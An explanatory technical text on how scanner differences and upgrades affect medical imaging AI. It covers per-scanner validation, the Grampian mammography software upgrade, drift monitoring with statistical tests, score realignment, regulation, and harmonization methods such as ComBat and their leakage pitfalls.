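A change in how common the disease is can also shift the calibration intercept, a. Suppose a model is well calibrated where 20% of patients have the disease and then moves to a hospital where 5% do. If the images are otherwise alike, patients with a predicted risk of 50% will have a true risk of about 17%. The developer should correct for this before attributing the shift to the scanner.

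### How many patients each scanner needs

An average over all scanners can hide a failure on one of them, so the results should also appear separately for each scanner. The difficulty is that each scanner then has few patients. If a model finds 45 of 50 cancers on a new scanner, its measured sensitivity is 90%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true sensitivities that fit this result:

```
[ p + z²/(2n)  ±  z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ]  /  (1 + z²/n)
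```

With p = 0.90, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the model could be missing between one cancer in 25 and one in five. If it finds only 40 of 50 cancers on a second scanner, the true difference between the scanners could range from 4 points in the second scanner's favour to 24 points against it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%, the test would need about 200 cancers per scanner. A screening programme with five cancers per thousand examinations would need about 40,000 examinations on each scanner to reach that number.

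*Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* (2026) reports the accuracy of a model that identifies the type of an MRI series. The model was 85.5% accurate on 2,272 Siemens series and 77.3% accurate on 22 Toshiba series. The 95% interval for Toshiba ran from 59% to 91%, which includes the Siemens accuracy, so the data can't show whether the model does worse on Toshiba machines.

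Some subgroups contain few or no patients. In PANDA's internal test, 604 of the 605 abnormal fetuses were scanned at 1.5 T. The test could measure false alarms at 3 T, using 41 normal fetuses, but not how often the model finds abnormalities at that field strength.

Testing a model on many patients from a few hospitals still leaves uncertainty about how it will perform at the next hospital. In the breast MRI study, the Dice score fell by 0.044, 0.218 and 0.114 at the three groups of centres. If falls at different centres follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a fourth centre runs from a gain of 0.31 to a fall of 0.56, which is too wide to be useful. More patients from the same three groups would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three groups.

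### Why a flawed model can pass

A model that relies on the scanner can do well at a new hospital if the scanner and disease are linked there as they were in the training data. For instance, a model that gives every portable X-ray a higher disease score may still gain accuracy from this at any hospital that uses portable machines for its sickest patients.

Testing a model at a new hospital is most likely to miss scanner bias when that hospital belongs to the same research project as the training hospitals. *MRI field strength predicts Alzheimer's disease* shows that ignoring field strength can bias the measured performance of networks trained on ADNI scans to predict who will develop dementia. If field strength and diagnosis are linked in the same way throughout the project, testing on a hospital left out of training won't reveal this bias. A hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently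 would provide a better test.

Before trusting a good external result, a developer should tabulate diagnosis by scanner in the external data too. If diagnosis and scanner are linked in the same way as in the training data, the external test needs the same within-scanner or matched comparison that an audit uses.

### Why a failure may not be the scanner's fault

When a model does worse on scans from another hospital, the scanner is only one possible cause. Health Data Management's *Differences in equipment and procedures complicates machine learning* describes a study in which networks that outline brain tumours did much worse when the training and test scans came from different hospitals, MD Anderson and Henry Ford. Most MD Anderson scans were at 1.5 T with 5-millimetre slices, while Henry Ford used 3 T and slices of 3 to 5 millimetres. The researchers suspected that these differences caused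 the drop, but the hospitals may also have treated different kinds of tumour or drawn the outlines differently.

The stroke study lists field strength, manufacturer, sequence settings and patient demographics as possible reasons for its lower scores, but does not measure how much each contributed. In the Parkinson's data, a plausible cause of the lower scores is that the healthy people came from another source. Smaller training sets may have contributed to the lower scores in the breast MRI study, and the labels had different meanings in the mammography benchmark.

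When a model scores lower on outside cases, a developer can run checks to narrow down the cause. If the score recovers after a second expert relabels the cases, the original labels caused the drop. If it recovers after the developer reweights the outside patients to match the training patients in age and severity, the mix of patients was probably the cause. The scanner becomes a more likely cause if the drop remains after both checks and the hospital, scanning similar patients on both machines, finds that the model does worse on the new machine than on the kind used in training. For CT, the hospital may also be able to reconstruct the same raw data with the kernel used in training. If this restores the model's accuracy, the hospital's original kernel caused the drop.

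## Scanner changes in clinical use, and how they are monitored

External tests take place before a hospital starts using a product. Afterwards, the hospital keeps replacing machines and installing software updates, and any of these changes can shift an AI model's scores even if the model itself has not changed. The best-documented case comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

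NHS Grampian, the University of Aberdeen and Kheiron Medical Technologies tested Mia, Kheiron's commercial software for reading mammograms, on past screening examinations. *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* describes this collaboration and lists the effect of machine software changes on Mia among its main findings.

Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and a score at or above a threshold means the woman should return for further tests. The study covered 55,916 examinations between April 2016 and March 2019, on five machines of one model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

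Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95 for cancers found at screening. But at its preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service recalled 5.0%. Mia's results did not affect anyone's care.

Kheiron then used part of the data to choose a threshold for this site. With the new threshold, the recall rate jumped on four of the machines, at a different date on each. According to the image headers, each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% under the new one.

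The different upgrade dates make this a strong natural experiment, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The human readers' results also stayed steady. The first reader's sensitivity went from 85.4% before the upgrade to 87.9% after it, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%.

Kheiron finally set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. The table gives the results for the 45,444 examinations that Kheiron did not use to choose the thresholds.

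| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds would have avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. The table leaves out cancers that screening missed, which biases the comparison against Mia. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

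It is uncertain which change to the images made the scores jump. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) attributes the jump to a change in sharpness that people could hardly see. It describes a fourfold rise in recalls and gives the new software version as 1.10.0.412, whereas the original study reports a threefold rise and version 1.8.

The problem did not end Mia's use in Grampian. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on GEMINI, a later evaluation of Mia in the live service. In the main workflow, screening with Mia found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading by two people, without increasing recalls.

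### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking holds

Suppose that healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and that the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above their average. If a new machine raises every score by m standard deviations, the share of healthy women above the threshold is

```
recall = 1 − Φ(1.645 − m)
```

where Φ is again the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. The table adds women with cancer, whose scores average 2 standard deviations higher and have the same spread.

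| Shift in all scores (m) | Healthy women recalled | Cancers flagged | AUC on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 5.0% | 64% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |

As in the earlier example of a replaced scanner, the AUC doesn't change. By this formula, a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations raises the recall rate from 11% to 30%, which is close to what happened in Grampian.

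A downward shift is more dangerous because it is easier to overlook. Staff soon notice when the software recalls twice as many women as before. If it recalls fewer, it may seem to have improved, and the cancers it missed may not be found for months or years.

A real upgrade may change some scores more than others. For example, if sharper images raised the scores of women with tiny calcium deposits more than those of other women, no new threshold could fully restore the old performance.

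### A newer machine and a silent trial in London

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested a different product, Google's mammography system, on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. It performed similarly across manufacturers, but among Hologic machines it recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women examined on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 examined on the older Lorad Selenia. The two groups were different women, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap.

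The researchers then ran a silent trial at 12 London sites for about two months in the winter of 2023–24, in which the system read new mammograms but had no influence on decisions. The starting thresholds came from data collected around 2016. After about two weeks, the team compared the system's recall rate with that of the first human reader and raised the threshold to keep the system's rate no more than 2 percentage points above the reader's.

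| Service | System, first period | First reader, first period | System, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Only the first service met the target. The AUC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 in both the old data and the trial, so the system's ranking had not worsened.

The scanner was only one possible cause of the excess recalls. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the human readers' behaviour and in the mix of cases. The trial included 73 cancers found at screening, too few to show whether the new thresholds had modestly reduced sensitivity.

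### How often the equipment changes

Grampian's upgrade was not unusual. Mackenzie and colleagues collected image headers from 498 mammography systems in the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. Each of the seven models had two to seven versions of its workstation software in use, with seven on the Selenia Dimensions. Hospitals had also chosen different processing styles and doses. Some Siemens machines ran at 80% of the standard dose and others at 150%.

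The team could follow the changes on 26 Hologic systems from 2011 to 2024. Between two and six software versions were in use at any time. One version remained in use for ten years, while others were gone after a year or two.

Training and test archives can lag behind these changes. The Lorad Selenia took about two-thirds of the past examinations in the Google study and more than half of those in the dataset that *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) describes, but none of the 498 systems in the national audit was a Lorad Selenia. A product can therefore be tested on a large British dataset and still have little evidence of how it performs on the machines that British hospitals now use.

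### Monitoring without diagnoses

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its results with confirmed diagnoses, but in screening these can take years. Cancers are also so rare that detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% may take tens of thousands of examinations, as calculated earlier. Hospitals can get earlier warnings from four kinds of data that don't require a diagnosis.

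| What the hospital checks | What it needs | How fast it reacts | Why an alarm may be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image headers | Complete headers and a list of the usual machines, versions and settings | At the first scan after a change | Many updates don't alter the images |
| Image quality | Phantom scans, or software that measures noise, contrast and sharpness | Within days for patient images, but at the next visit for phantoms | The model may not respond to the property that changed |
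| Model outputs | Scores from a reference period | Days to weeks, depending on the size of the shift and the number of patients | Sicker patients also raise the scores |
| Image features | An encoder and stored features from a reference period | Often after a few hundred examinations | The features may include details that the model ignores |

Checking headers is the easiest method, but the software version number alone is not enough. Hologic stores its processing settings in one long field, which grew from 11 entries in the oldest software in the audit to 145 in the newest. Machines with the same software often had different values in this field. A monitoring program should compare the whole field and report any difference, even if nobody outside the company knows what the changed entry means. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that headers can be incomplete or wrong, so an unchanged header doesn't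 prove the images are unchanged.

Phantom scans can reveal a change that the header describes only in code. The audit includes two images of the same phantom, taken five months apart on one Fujifilm machine with similar exposures. The machine received new software and processing settings in between, and the second image had visibly higher contrast. But the physics team that followed the Hologic machines typically visited each one every six months, so an upgrade could go unnoticed for months unless it triggered an extra visit. Processing software may also treat a phantom differently from a breast. Automated checks on patient images, such as those in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, can run much more often.

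### Watching the scores

The simplest output check is the recall rate, as in the London trial. A *cumulative sum chart*, a method from factory quality control, makes the check more sensitive by adding up small deviations from day to day:

```
S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + (x − μ)/σ − 0.5)
```

Here x is today's recall rate, μ is the usual rate and σ is the normal day-to-day spread. The chart gives an alarm when S exceeds a limit, often 5. A second chart with the sign reversed detects falls in the recall rate.

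Suppose a service examines 100 women a day and its software normally recalls 5% of them. Chance gives a daily spread of about 2.2 percentage points. If a new machine raises the rate to 12.6%, S grows by about 3 a day and passes the limit on the second day. If the rate falls to 1.6%, S grows by about 1 a day and passes it on the fifth. Both estimates assume that every woman is examined on the new machine. If only one machine in five has changed, a chart for the whole service takes longer to reveal the change, which is a good reason to keep a separate chart for each machine.

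The recall rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, like the one in the mammography audit, compares the whole distribution of scores with that of a reference period, so it can also detect a shift that has not yet moved many patients across the threshold.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* combined this test with a random forest to monitor a model that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The method detected sudden changes in the X-ray machine's manufacturer, the patients' age and the hospital department, and reacted most strongly to the change in manufacturer. The model's AUC fell after the same changes.

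### Comparing image features

A scanner can change an image without noticeably changing the distribution of scores. To detect this, a hospital can pass old and new images through an encoder and compare the resulting features. A common measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

```
MMD² = average similarity within the old set
     + average similarity within the new set
     − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

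similarity(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ)
```

Each z is the list of features for one image, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one set, 0.62 within the other and 0.55 between them, then MMD² is 0.12. MMD² should be close to 0 if the sets come from the same distribution.

To judge whether a value of 0.12 could be due to chance, the software pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the value for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value of at least 0.12.

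*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on a model's outputs with tests on image features. In one experiment, the researchers changed the mix of six scanners in an American mammography collection. With 250 new examinations, output tests detected 25% of these changes, while tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. Output tests did better when the researchers changed how common the disease or other target label was, because a disease model's outputs respond directly to such a change. A hospital that wants to detect both kinds of change needs both kinds of test.

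*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. It used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare features, model outputs and both combined. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUC for 14 findings hardly changed. A drift alarm can therefore reflect a real change in the data without any measurable loss in performance.

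A steady average doesn't prove that the model is safe. In the study, varying the share of patients from each hospital site changed average performance by less than 3%, but results for some individual findings changed more.

Whether a test detects a change depends heavily on the number of images. Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of men in the new data. With 500 images, the test never detected the change, even when men made up an extra half of the sample. With 4,000 images, the test detected it once the added share reached 40%. A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. None of these experiments changed the scanner, so they don't show how many images a hospital would need to detect a new machine.

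Monitoring can also raise false alarms by chance. With a p-value limit of 0.05 and a test every day, a hospital where nothing has changed would have about 18 false alarms a year on average. A stricter limit means fewer false alarms but delays detection of real changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested control methods on a simulated stream of 100 images a day for 60 days. The methods detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays, and another from the NIH collection to the Spanish PadChest collection. Both are much larger changes than a typical software update.

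### A new scanner or sicker patients?

The same alarm can require different responses, depending on its cause. In the threshold example, suppose that almost everyone is healthy and the software recalls 5% of them. A scanner that raises all scores by 0.7 standard deviations increases the recall rate to about 17%. The rate would also be about 17% at a clinic where the scanner is unchanged but 20% of patients have the disease. The first site should adjust the scores, but the second should leave the threshold alone, since many of the extra recalls are correct.

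Roschewitz and colleagues propose a way to tell these cases apart without diagnoses:

1. Test whether the outputs or features differ between the reference images and the new ones.
2. If they do, use the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new images.
3. Resample the reference images so that the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute it to prevalence.
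5. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. If resampling has removed a difference in outputs, conclude that prevalence has changed too.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and report that it accurately distinguished changes in prevalence, changes in the images and mixtures of the two.

The second step is the weak point because it estimates prevalence from scores that the new scanner may also have shifted. If a scanner raises every score, the estimate could be too high, and the method could report a mixture when only the scanner has changed. The fifth step also counts a different ratio of men to women as a change in the images, so it can't identify the scanner as the cause. The headers can help by showing whether the shift began with a new machine or software version.

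### Realigning scores without diagnoses

Once a hospital has good evidence that the scanner caused the shift, it can try to correct the scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, match the distribution of scores on the new scanner to that on a reference scanner:

```
corrected score = F_ref⁻¹( F_new(score) )
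```

F_new gives the share of patients on the new scanner with a lower score, and F_ref⁻¹ converts that share to the reference score with the same share below it. A patient at the 95th percentile on the new scanner therefore gets the 95th-percentile score from the old one. The correction preserves the order of patients on the new scanner, so it can fix a threshold problem but can't improve the AUC within that scanner.

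The researchers used Hologic images to set a breast cancer model's threshold at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested the model on images from three other manufacturers' machines. The table gives *Youden's index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Manufacturer | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
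| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Only the IMS Giotto result improved on this measure. For the other two, the correction largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity, but one rose by about as much as the other fell. The method needed about 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner. It also kept the balance in simulations of a gradual switch to a new machine and of an update that sharpened the images. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, Mia's developer, and the scanner changes were simulated with archived images, so the method still needs independent tests in working hospitals.

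The main assumption behind score matching is that the two groups of patients are equally ill. In the clinic where 20% of patients have the disease and the scanner has not changed, the software flags 64% of the diseased patients at the original threshold. If the hospital matches the clinic's scores to those of a healthy screening population, the software can again recall only 5% of all patients, and it flags just 24% of those with the disease.

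About 1% of women in routine screening have cancer, and a small change in that share barely affects the overall distribution. The method is therefore safer there than in an emergency department.

The London team used the human recall rate as a guide, which is quicker than using known outcomes but works only if readers' behaviour stays fairly stable. The Grampian study avoided this assumption by choosing thresholds with known outcomes, but it needed data from 200 women with confirmed cancer. Too few of the women examined after the upgrade had cancer, so the researchers had to add 35 cancer cases from one machine.

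### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a specific regulation for software that detects and diagnoses disease in radiology images. The product's labelling must describe compatible imaging hardware and protocols, and summarize the performance tests, including analyses by factors such as imaging equipment. If the label listed only scanner models, a hospital would still not know whether the product was compatible with its scanner's software version.

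The FDA also accepts *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes how it will change a model and test the result. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could cover setting a new threshold for a new scanner. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release, but FDA guidance is not binding.

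The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, though these duties do not yet apply. Manufacturers will have to use data suited to the setting where the device will operate and monitor its performance after sale, and hospitals will have to monitor its operation.

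Most of these rules concern the company that makes the AI, but a scanner upgrade usually comes from another company. Mackenzie and colleagues note that manufacturers' release notes are not always complete, and that medical physics departments do little routine testing of image processing. They recommend that hospitals, physicists and manufacturers work together on changes, and that hospitals test AI products at installation and monitor them for as long as they are in use.

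Some upgrades can't be reversed, so a hospital with several machines has good reason to upgrade one first. It can then compare that machine's scores with the others' before upgrading the rest.

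## Making images and measurements comparable before training

Developers can correct a model's output after a scanner changes by realigning its scores. They can also adjust the images, or the measurements taken from them, before training, an approach called *harmonization*. Even if the adjusted images look alike, or a classifier can no longer identify their site, harmonization helps patients only if the model makes better diagnoses on scanners not used in training.

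### Agreed protocols and phantoms

The most direct remedy is to make every scan the same way. AuntMinnieEurope's congress report calls this the cleanest strategy, but also the hardest to apply to existing scans.

Two manufacturers' MRI scanners can use the same repetition time and echo time and still produce different signals, because they can differ in the shape of their radio pulses and in how they spoil leftover magnetization, which operators usually can't see or change. With an open tool such as Pulseq, a researcher writes the whole sequence once, and an interpreter on each manufacturer's scanner runs the same file.

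In *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Yang and colleagues describe a test of Pulseq on two scanners from different manufacturers. Measurements of water diffusion in a phantom were 2.5 times more reproducible between the scanners with Pulseq than with the manufacturers' own sequences. In people, Pulseq cut the error between scanners in fractional anisotropy (how strongly water movement favours one direction) by 35–50%. These gains are in measurement rather than diagnosis, and nobody has yet tested such sequences on a large scale.

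Evidence from disease classifiers is less encouraging. Saqib and Horovitz (2024), in *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, studied 216 people with Parkinson's disease and 156 healthy volunteers from 11 scanners. Six of the scanners belonged to PPMI, a project whose sites use a harmonized sequence. Classifiers trained and validated on one PPMI scanner at a time had AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.62. The best classifier trained on all 11 scanners without further correction had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.68 on the same six. The classifiers performed poorly despite the harmonized sequence, but scanner differences may not be the cause. Most PPMI patients were within a year of diagnosis, when the disease has changed the brain little.

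Processing images with the same software doesn't remove all differences between sites. *Regional brain morphology and current antidepressant use*, a study of 32 international cohorts, used the same FreeSurfer procedure and quality checks everywhere. Site differences remained, so the researchers added a statistical correction.

Phantoms can help when a scan measures a physical quantity. Suppose a phantom contains two materials with T1 values of 500 and 1,500 ms, and a scanner measures them as 520 and 1,590 ms. The scanner's readings then follow

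```
measured = 1.07 × true − 15
```

After calibration against a phantom, a T1 reading of 1,055 ms in a patient corresponds to a true value of 1,000 ms. This correction works for T1 maps and Hounsfield units, but not for ordinary MRI brightness, which has no true value to recover. It is valid only if tissue responds to the scanner as the phantom does.

### Rescaling brightness

Developers who already have their images usually start by adjusting brightness. *Min–max scaling* sets the darkest pixel of each image to 0 and the brightest to 1. *Z-scoring* subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the standard deviation. Both methods are linear, so they can't correct for a scanner that changes brightness nonlinearly.

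Suppose one X-ray machine displays three tissues at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another displays them at the squares of those values, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. Adding 0.16 to the second machine's values corrects the darkest and brightest tissues, but the middle one ends up at 0.41 instead of 0.5. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-Vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* tested common normalization methods on real X-rays from several vendors and likewise found that simple linear transforms could not correct the differences.

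Histogram matching can correct a curve like this one, because it replaces each brightness value with the value at the same percentile of a reference image. It did not make sites harder to identify in the Parkinson's dataset described earlier, and it can also hide disease. Suppose healthy brain tissue has an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and lesions fill 5% of a patient's brain at a brightness of about 160. If the reference brain is healthy, matching gives the patient's brightest 5% of voxels the values of the reference's brightest 5%, which start at about 116. A typical lesion voxel drops from 160 to 120, so the contrast between lesion and healthy tissue shrinks from 60 to about 20.

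Two methods use only part of the image as the standard. White Stripe scales each brain scan by the brightness of its normal-looking white matter, though Yang and colleagues warn that white matter may not be a stable standard in people whose disease affects it. RAVEL identifies patterns of variation in the fluid around the brain, on the assumption that differences there are technical, and subtracts these patterns from every voxel.

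The best evidence that basic image preparation can matter on unfamiliar scanners comes from the aneurysm network of Vach and colleagues, which raised far more false alarms without it. Brightness scaling was only one of several preparation steps, so the reduction in false alarms can't be attributed to scaling alone.

The evidence for X-rays is harder to interpret. In *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model*, Singthongchai and Wangkhamhan (2026) used four public chest X-ray datasets and three network designs to compare min–max scaling and z-scoring with a method that crops the image and standardizes its histogram. The combined method generally improved accuracy, but some of the gain may come from cropping alone, which can remove markers and borders that models can use as shortcuts.

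*AI reduces variability in spine imaging*, a news report, describes a similar method for spine X-rays. During training, software matched each image's brightness distribution to that of randomly chosen images from outside centres, without changing which pixels were darker than others. This narrowed the brightness differences between the internal and external datasets. But a centre that supplies reference images has contributed to training, so results from that centre no longer count as a fully external test.

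### ComBat: correcting a table of measurements

Many brain studies use measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex in each region, instead of whole images. *ComBat* is the standard method for correcting these measurements. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published it in 2007 for gene-expression data, because samples processed in different batches gave different readings. Fortin and colleagues applied it to diffusion MRI in 2017 and to cortical thickness in 2018, treating each scanner or site as a batch. Yang and colleagues still describe this type of correction as the dominant choice for studies of existing scans.

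ComBat fits the following model to each measurement separately:

```
y = a + X·b + g(site) + d(site)·e
```

Here y is one person's measurement and a is the overall average. X holds the traits whose effects the researcher wants to keep, such as age and sex, and b gives the size of those effects. The site adds g to everyone's measurement and multiplies the remaining variation, e, by d. The corrected value removes the site's offset and spread but keeps the effects of the traits in X:

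```
corrected y = (y − a − X·b − g) / d  +  a + X·b
```

Suppose the model predicts a cortex 2.50 mm thick for someone of a given age and sex, and the person's measurement is 2.62 mm. If the scanner adds 0.10 mm and increases the spread by a factor of 1.2, the corrected thickness is (2.62 − 2.50 − 0.10)/1.2 + 2.50, or about 2.52 mm.

The difficulty is estimating g and d at a site with few people. ComBat does this with *empirical Bayes*, a method that uses the other measurements from the same site to steady each estimate. As *Distributed Harmonization* (2024) sets out, it starts by standardizing each measurement. The main steps are:

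```
1. Standardize:          z = (y − a − X·b) / s
2. Estimate the offset:  ĝ = average of z at the site
3. Shrink the offset:    g* = (n·t²·ĝ + d*²·ḡ) / (n·t² + d*²)
4. Shrink the spread:    d*² = (θ + ½·Σ(z − g*)²) / (n/2 + λ − 1)
5. Correct:              corrected y = s·(z − g*) / d*  +  a + X·b
```

In these formulas, s is the measurement's standard deviation after removing the effects of traits and site, and n is the number of people at the site. The site's offsets over all measurements have mean ḡ and variance t². The constants θ and λ describe how spread varies among the site's measurements. Steps 3 and 4 depend on each other, so the software repeats them until the values settle.

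Suppose a site's offsets average 0.3 standard deviations with a variance t² of 0.04, but one brain region has a raw offset of 0.9. With 10 people and d*² equal to 1, ComBat gives the raw offset a weight of 0.4/1.4, or 29%, and uses an offset of 0.47. With 100 people, the weight rises to 80% and the offset to 0.78. ComBat gives the raw offset less weight when the site is small because a surprising value is then more likely to be chance.

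Shrinkage can't make the correction reliable for a site with very few scans. Saqib and Horovitz put the minimum at about 20 scans per scanner, and their results fluctuated wildly when they included a scanner with few scans. Speakers at the congress covered by AuntMinnieEurope asked for a few dozen. Shrinkage can also be wrong when a scanner affects one part of the brain more than others, for example because of an uneven magnetic field, since it pulls a real local offset towards the average.

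### What ComBat leaves behind

ComBat assumes that age and other traits have the same effect at every site. If they don't, it can't correctly align two populations, according to *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025). Suppose the cortex thins by 0.004 mm a year in one site's participants and by 0.008 mm a year in the other's. If the groups are the same size and similar in age, ComBat fits a single slope of about 0.006 mm a year. It can align the groups at their average age, but 20 years above or below that age, they still differ by about 0.08 mm.

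ComBat also treats each measurement separately, so the correlations between measurements can still reveal the scanner. For example, the thicknesses of two brain regions might have the same average and spread on two scanners, but a correlation of 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other. The variance of the difference between the two thicknesses is then four times as large on the first scanner, and a classifier can use this to tell the scanners apart. A later method, CovBat, adjusts the correlations too.

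*DeepComBat* combines ComBat with a neural network. The researchers tested it on cortical thickness in 663 people from ADNI, comparing Siemens scanners with those of other manufacturers. It left little scanner information in the data and kept the biological information they checked. This is better than removing scanner information alone, but it doesn't show that diagnosis would improve on a new scanner.

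Researchers must also decide what counts as a batch. Wachinger and colleagues extended ComBat to explicitly remove the effects of manufacturer and field strength as well as site. *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (2026) describes software that chooses the batch variable. It picked the right one in 92.9% of simulated trials that had a scanner or other batch effect. However, the effects in the two real patient collections were near or below the size at which it began to work reliably, so the simulated success rate may not apply to them.

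### When the correction removes the disease

Suppose every patient was scanned on a scanner that adds 0.10 mm to measured cortical thickness, and every control on one that adds nothing. If the disease thins the cortex by 0.10 mm, the two effects cancel and both groups have the same average measured thickness. ComBat then finds no difference between the scanners and leaves the data unchanged. The table compares this case with two others in which ComBat is run without the diagnoses and makes the scanner averages equal.

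| True effect of patients' scanner | True effect of disease | Patients minus controls, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 mm | −0.10 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.10 mm | −0.10 mm | 0 |
| −0.10 mm | 0 | −0.10 mm | 0 |

The correction gives the right answer only in the last row. The last two rows start from identical data, so nothing in the scans shows which situation is true, as in the earlier brightness example. Including the diagnosis in X does not change this.

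Scans of travelling subjects would show the 0.10 mm offset in the first row, and a version of ComBat called TS-ComBat uses such scans to estimate the site effects.

Partial overlap causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose one site has 100 patients and 10 controls, another has 10 patients and 100 controls, and the scanners are identical. A disease that thins the cortex by 0.10 mm makes the site averages differ by about 0.08 mm. If ComBat is run without the diagnoses as a covariate, it treats this difference as a scanner effect and removes it. The average difference between all patients and all controls then shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.03 mm.

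### Leakage: when test data or diagnoses enter the correction

To avoid this loss, researchers often add the diagnosis to X. This can be reasonable in a study that only compares groups. When testing a diagnostic model, however, it causes *leakage*, meaning that the model receives information it wouldn't have in real use. ComBat needs each test patient's diagnosis to correct the measurements from which the model is supposed to predict it.

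The formula for the corrected value shows how the answer gets in. If y stays the same and the diagnosis changes from healthy to diseased, the corrected value changes by

```
b · (1 − 1/d)
```

With a disease effect b of −0.10 mm and a spread factor d of 1.25, the change is −0.02 mm. This is small, but every measurement from that scanner changes by a similar amount. If the classifier uses 100 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 mm, these changes alone could allow it to separate patients from controls with an AUC of 0.83.

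Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues measured the consequences in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024). They built some datasets in which the answer was strongly linked to the site and others in which it was balanced across sites. For dementia and mild cognitive impairment, the linked dataset had the same 100-to-10 arrangement as the example above. The table includes their method, PrettYharmonize, which corrects each test scan once for every possible answer and trains a second model to combine the resulting predictions. It never uses the true answer for a test scan.

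| Task | Data | No correction | ComBat given the test answers | ComBat not given the answers | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia or mild impairment (AUC) | Linked | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| | Balanced | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sex (AUC) | Linked | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| | Balanced | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Age (average error, years) | Linked | 6.2 | 4.3 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
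| | Balanced | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

When outcomes were balanced across sites, no correction meaningfully improved on pooling the uncorrected scans. When site and outcome were linked, ComBat removed much of the information the model needed unless it was given the outcomes. Supplying them seemed to improve predictions of dementia and age, but the gains are doubtful. In the linked dementia data, site alone would give an AUC of 0.91, higher than any method in the table. For age, each site covered a different range, so guessing the site's average age would give an error of roughly 3.5 years.

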